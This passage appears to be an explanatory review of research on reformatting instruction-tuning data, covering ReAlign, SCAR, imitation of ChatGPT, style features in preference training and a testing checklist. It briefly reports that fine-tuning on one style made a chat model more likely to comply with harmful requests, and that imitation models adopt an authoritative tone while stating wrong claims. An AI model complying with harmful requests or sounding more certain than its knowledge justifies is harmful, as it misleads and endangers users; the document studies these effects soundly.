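4. GPT-3.5-Turbo receives the question, the original answer, the format and any evidence. It rewrites the answer only if the format suits the question. ReAlign never rewrites stories, poems, translations or summaries.
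5. A filter restores the original answer if the new one is less than half as long, if only one of the two contains code, or if a rewritten exam answer lacks the correct result.

GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote two versions of each answer and the program kept the longer one, which builds a slight preference for length into the data.

### Gains in general quality

The researchers fine-tuned two base models on the original and ReAlign versions of three general datasets. These were Open-Platypus (25,000 questions, mainly on science and logic), No Robots (10,000 examples written by skilled people) and Alpaca. GPT-3.5 judged the models' answers on AlpacaEval, and GPT-4 judged them on MT-Bench.

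| Base model | Training data | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Open-Platypus | 55.7% → 58.2% | 5.94 → 5.88 |
| Llama-2-13B | No Robots | 44.3% → 48.1% | 5.48 → 5.62 |
| Llama-2-13B | Alpaca | 46.1% → 49.2% | 4.86 → 5.27 |
| Mistral-7B | Open-Platypus | 59.6% → 61.3% | 6.58 → 6.80 |
| Mistral-7B | No Robots | 44.2% → 48.3% | 5.44 → 5.46 |
| Mistral-7B | Alpaca | 51.2% → 52.7% | 5.66 → 5.76 |

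The gains are modest. All six win rates rose, but four of the increases are smaller than the sampling error on AlpacaEval, which is about 3.5 points. Rewriting changed only 16% to 30% of the answers in these datasets, which limits how large the gains could be.

Longer training answers don't explain the improvement. Rewriting shortened the Open-Platypus answers from 225 to 207 tokens on average, left the No Robots answers at 212, and lengthened the Alpaca answers from 66 to 72. But the win rates aren't corrected for the length or formatting of the trained models' own answers. When people and GPT-4 compared answers for readability, people declared more ties than GPT-4 did, and the researchers suspect that GPT-4 was swayed too much by surface format.

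With about 5% of Alpaca's answers rewritten, or some 2,600, Llama-2-13B made about two-thirds of the gain that it made with all the rewritten answers. That is less than 0.2 points, since the full gain was only from 5.17 to 5.44 on the paper's combined ten-point scale. The result fits the evidence from prompts, where a single exemplar also provides much of the improvement.

### Gains in mathematics

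The largest improvements were in mathematics, where the researchers rewrote every training answer. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, after fine-tuning on different versions of its training answers. Accuracy depends only on the final number, so a judge's preferences can't affect it.

| Training answers | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.8% | 61.3% |
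| Original with a detailed explanation | 48.6% | 53.4% |
| ReAlign | 56.6% | 68.2% |
| ReAlign, with calculations separate from the text | 55.6% | 62.1% |
| ReAlign, with special marks around equations | 57.0% | 63.6% |

ReAlign made the training answers two and a half times as long, from 131 to 328 tokens, so the gain could have come from more reasoning rather than better layout. As a test, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote detailed explanations without ReAlign's format. These were slightly longer than ReAlign's answers, at 342 tokens on average, but helped Llama by less than two points and hurt Mistral by almost eight, so length alone isn't enough. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, though, the explanations worked about as well as ReAlign for Llama (7.3% against 7.1%).

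The size of Mistral's gain is uncertain because elsewhere the paper reports 57.6% and 62.5% for what appears to be the same comparison between original and reformatted answers. The two reports differ by four to six points, about the size of the gain. The researchers conclude that the formats people find easiest to read work best, but Llama did slightly better with the unusual marks around equations.

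The gain also carried over to different problems. Llama solved 14.5% of the school problems after training on the original MATH answers and 25.2% after training on the rewritten ones. Mistral solved 28.4% and 38.2%. Answers that set out one calculation at a time probably help a model use arithmetic it can already do.

### How much comes from format and how much from evidence

The maths answers used no search results, so their whole gain came from rewriting. For general questions, the researchers trained Llama-2-13B on versions of Open-Platypus with one part of the method removed. They averaged the scores from two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and had GPT-4 rate the factuality of 100 answers from 1 to 10.

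| Training answers | General quality | Knowledge tests | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.18 | 39.65 | 5.1 |
| Reformatted, no evidence | 6.18 | 40.6 | 5.3 |
| Reformatted, with evidence | 6.24 | 41.35 | 5.5 |
| Reformatted even where the format doesn't fit, with evidence | 6.17 | 39.8 | 5.6 |

Format alone accounts for about half of the factuality gain and slightly more than half of the gain on the knowledge tests. It added nothing to general quality on this dataset, though the full method added only 0.06. With 100 questions, a difference of 0.2 in factuality could easily be noise, so the split is only a rough estimate.

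The last row shows the downside of forcing a format on every question. The model became slightly more factual, probably because more of its training answers contained search results, but it lost the gain in general quality. The researchers think forced rewriting weakens instruction-following because it ignores the requirements of some questions.

### Whether a uniform style helps

ReAlign makes answers more alike as well as tidier. Li, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, examined whether consistency matters in itself, and they divided style into two parts:

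- linguistic form, which covers sentence structure, connecting words, punctuation and layout;
- instructional surprisal, which is how unexpected the content of an answer is, given the question. Asked about sorting algorithms, GPT-3.5-Turbo reliably offers merge sort or quick sort, while a person may suggest something obscure.

They measured surprisal with perplexity, which rises as a language model assigns lower probability to the answer's tokens. To separate surprisal at form from surprisal at content, they made three versions of each training set. The first had answers written by people. In the second, a chat model rewrote those answers, changing the form but keeping the content. In the third, the chat model answered the questions from scratch, which changed both.

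They then fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B on 944 programming questions and Llama-3-8B on 407 questions from the LIMA dataset. The table gives the share of coding problems solved on the first attempt and the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Training answers | Coding problems | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 26.6% | 1.9% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5-Turbo | 29.8% | 3.6% |
| Written from scratch by GPT-3.5-Turbo | 31.0% | 5.7% |
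| Rewritten by Llama-2-13B-chat | 26.6% | 3.8% |
| Written from scratch by Llama-2-13B-chat | 26.4% | 6.2% |

Rewriting alone nearly doubled the win rate, even after correcting for length, and answers written from scratch raised it further. Li and colleagues attribute the first increase to consistent form and the second to consistent surprisal. They conclude that among datasets of similar quality, those with a more uniform style produce better models.

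The experiment doesn't isolate consistency, however. Every consistent set was written in a chat model's manner, and both the judge and the opponent were chat models. Answers written from scratch were more predictable on average as well as more uniform, so they may have been easier for the base model to learn. The measures of consistency also don't always match the gains. When GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote the LIMA answers, the spread of their vocabulary measure fell only from 20.5 to 18.4, yet the win rate almost doubled. A uniform but plain set, such as answers by one terse human expert, would be a better test.

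Correctness still matters. Llama-2-13B-chat's coding answers were among the most consistent, but GPT-4 rated them 1.85 for helpfulness and 1.70 for correctness, against 3.29 and 3.70 for the human answers. Training on them gave no improvement over training on the human answers.

Li and colleagues used these findings to build SCAR, a model that ranks training examples. It learns to score a chat model's own answer above its rewrite of a human answer, and the rewrite above the human original, but only when both answers in a pair pass a quality threshold. Without the threshold, a ranker trained on weak answers tended to select consistent but wrong ones.

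SCAR works best on data from mixed sources. OLMo-7B had a win rate of 3.86% after its developers tuned it on 320,000 examples from many sources. It reached 5.64% with 5,000 examples that SCAR chose and 4.08% with 2,500. When a single model had written all the answers, SCAR usually beat other methods by one to three points. A developer who has already reformatted a whole dataset with one model will therefore probably gain little from selecting examples for consistency.

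### Copying the style without the accuracy

A more serious objection is that training on a stronger model's answers may only make a weak model sound strong. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of their best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

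The models had learned to imitate ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT used a list, the untuned LLaMA model also used one 13% of the time, and the model with the most training data did so 81% of the time, compared with 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the tuned model explained a machine learning method with an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its claims were wrong.

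The same training lowered the 13B model's score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, from 20 to 15. ChatGPT scored 31. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly helps a model express what it already knows, and that improving the base model raises accuracy much more.

When the researchers trained the model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test, its score rose to 27. They take this as evidence that copying one narrow skill works. But these training answers were only a few words long, and the test requires an exact match, so some of the rise may come from learning the expected format. Similarly, some of the earlier fall may come from learning to chat, and the researchers suggest that the conversational style conflicted with the benchmark.

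Reformatting avoids part of this problem because the facts come from the original answers rather than from a stronger model's memory. But the rewriting model can still add claims, and the trained model may learn to sound more certain than its knowledge justifies.

### Later work on reasoning

Research since 2023 has found that imitation can improve reasoning, especially in mathematics, where the way a model sets out its work is part of solving the problem. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned models on long worked solutions that include reflection and backtracking. The structure of the solutions was critical to performance, but training on wrong solutions or removing typical reasoning words had little effect.

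*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions used connecting words and human-sounding phrases about as often as DeepSeek-R1. The researchers suggest that the copied style may itself be a more effective way to reason. *Towards Reasoning Era* (2025), a survey, reports that students fine-tuned on selected reasoning from stronger models sometimes outperformed their teachers.

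*Beyond Templates* (2025) estimated how likely small models were to reach the right answer after copying each step of an expert's solution. Past a certain point, further copying lowered performance, so the paper adapts the examples to what the student model can follow.

These results narrow the 2023 finding but do not overturn it. A worked layout can help a model use a skill it partly has, but nothing here suggests that the layout can supply a date or name the model does not know.

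### Switching off style during preference training

Style can also dominate a later stage of training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) tested this on two already tuned Gemma-2 models. They left the models' weights unchanged and trained an adapter, a small added component, to strengthen or weaken individual features of the internal state. A sparse autoencoder had already separated these features. A language model used their descriptions to label some as related to style, such as lists and punctuation, and others as related to alignment, such as honesty and safety.

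The adapter relied mainly on style features. In the 2B model, disabling its changes to style features raised the training loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while disabling its changes to alignment features raised it only to 2.63. Per feature, style features mattered 37 times as much as alignment features in the 2B model and about six times as much in the 9B model.

Ferrao and colleagues then trained new adapters that couldn't change the style features. The table gives accuracy on a truthfulness test and on school maths, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

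| Model | Version | Truthfulness | School maths | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Before preference training | 55.77% | 53.45% | 8.48% |
| 2B | Adapter | 56.10% | 7.05% | 0.98% |
| 2B | Adapter without style features | 60.13% | 1.97% | 2.93% |
| 9B | Before preference training | 61.02% | 75.73% | 34.71% |
| 9B | Adapter | 62.08% | 0.00% | 0.20% |
| 9B | Adapter without style features | 62.80% | 18.57% | 5.57% |

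Switching off the style features raised truthfulness in both models, though by less than a point in the 9B one. Maths got worse in the smaller model and better in the larger one. The researchers suggest that the smaller model's style features are more entangled with its calculations. Both models wrote far worse answers after the training than before it, with or without style features. The study is good evidence that this kind of training exploits style, but a poor guide to how a usable model would behave with its style features switched off. The adapter also acted on just one layer, and the feature labels agreed only moderately with human labels.

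### Side effects of a uniform format

A model trained on one format may use it where it doesn't belong. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) describes models that answer casual questions with bullet points and add headings nobody requested. It argues that the same habit causes the overused dashes and stock transitions in their prose. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require a training experiment.

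A dataset reformatted by a language model probably takes on that model's formatting style. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models format text differently, with ChatGPT tending to use headings and bold key points and Claude tending to use simpler lists.

Fine-tuning on a single style can also make a model less safe. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a chat model on instructions in one style, such as requests for lists, made it more likely to comply with harmful requests in a similar style. A sensible precaution is to include refusals in the new format and keep some of the data in other styles.

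Removing lists also has side effects. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) fine-tuned a model on 519 answers rewritten as short prose. The share of the model's answers with bullet points fell from 97.3% to 0.6%, and their median length fell from at least 1,329 characters to 152. The model also gave unprompted investment warnings about 22 percentage points less often.

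Most of that loss came from length. When Han fixed the length of the answers, the gap between the two models shrank to between 3 and 5 points at 400 characters or more, and to about zero at 200 or fewer. Han couldn't confirm afterwards which version of the model had produced each set of these answers. The restyled model also answered questions about social groups slightly more often when the text gave too little information, by 0.8 points on average, while models trained on the original answers to the same prompts did so 1.5 points less often. The target answers therefore caused the change, but the experiment didn't establish which of their features was responsible.

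### Testing a reformatted dataset

A developer can find out whether reformatting is worthwhile before paying to rewrite a whole dataset.

1. Draw a random sample of a few thousand examples. ReAlign's result with 5% of Alpaca suggests that this is enough to show most of the effect.
2. Write a format for each common task, and let the rewriting model leave an answer alone when the format doesn't fit. Rewriting is safer than generating new answers. In *PersonaFactory* (2026), generating new replies in a chosen style raised the share in that style from 25.7% to 79.5%, compared with new replies in no set style, but lowered the share whose content matched the original from 42.4% to 25.4%.
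3. Have a program check that names, numbers and code from the original survive, and restore the original if they don't. This may undo a lot of rewriting. When the *PersonaFactory* researchers restyled existing replies, they had to keep the original on 35% of turns because a protected passage had gone missing.
4. Have a person compare at least 100 pairs sentence by sentence, looking for new claims, stronger wording and lost caveats. Finding no errors in 100 pairs still allows a true error rate of up to about 3%, which would be 1,500 faulty answers in a dataset of 50,000.
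5. Fine-tune the same base model on the original and the reformatted sample, with identical settings and at least three random seeds each. If rewriting makes the answers longer, add a version with equally long explanations but no special layout, as the ReAlign researchers did.
6. Have a judge compare the models' answers in both orders, once as written and once with the markdown removed, and report raw and length-controlled win rates. The difference between the two comparisons shows how much of the lead depends on visible formatting.
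7. Run tests that a judge's taste can't affect, such as maths problems and instructions that ask for a particular layout. Include questions that need one line, questions that the model can't answer from the information given, and harmful requests written in the new style.

If the reformatted version does better only when its markdown is visible, a few people should read both sets of answers and say whether the layout helps them.
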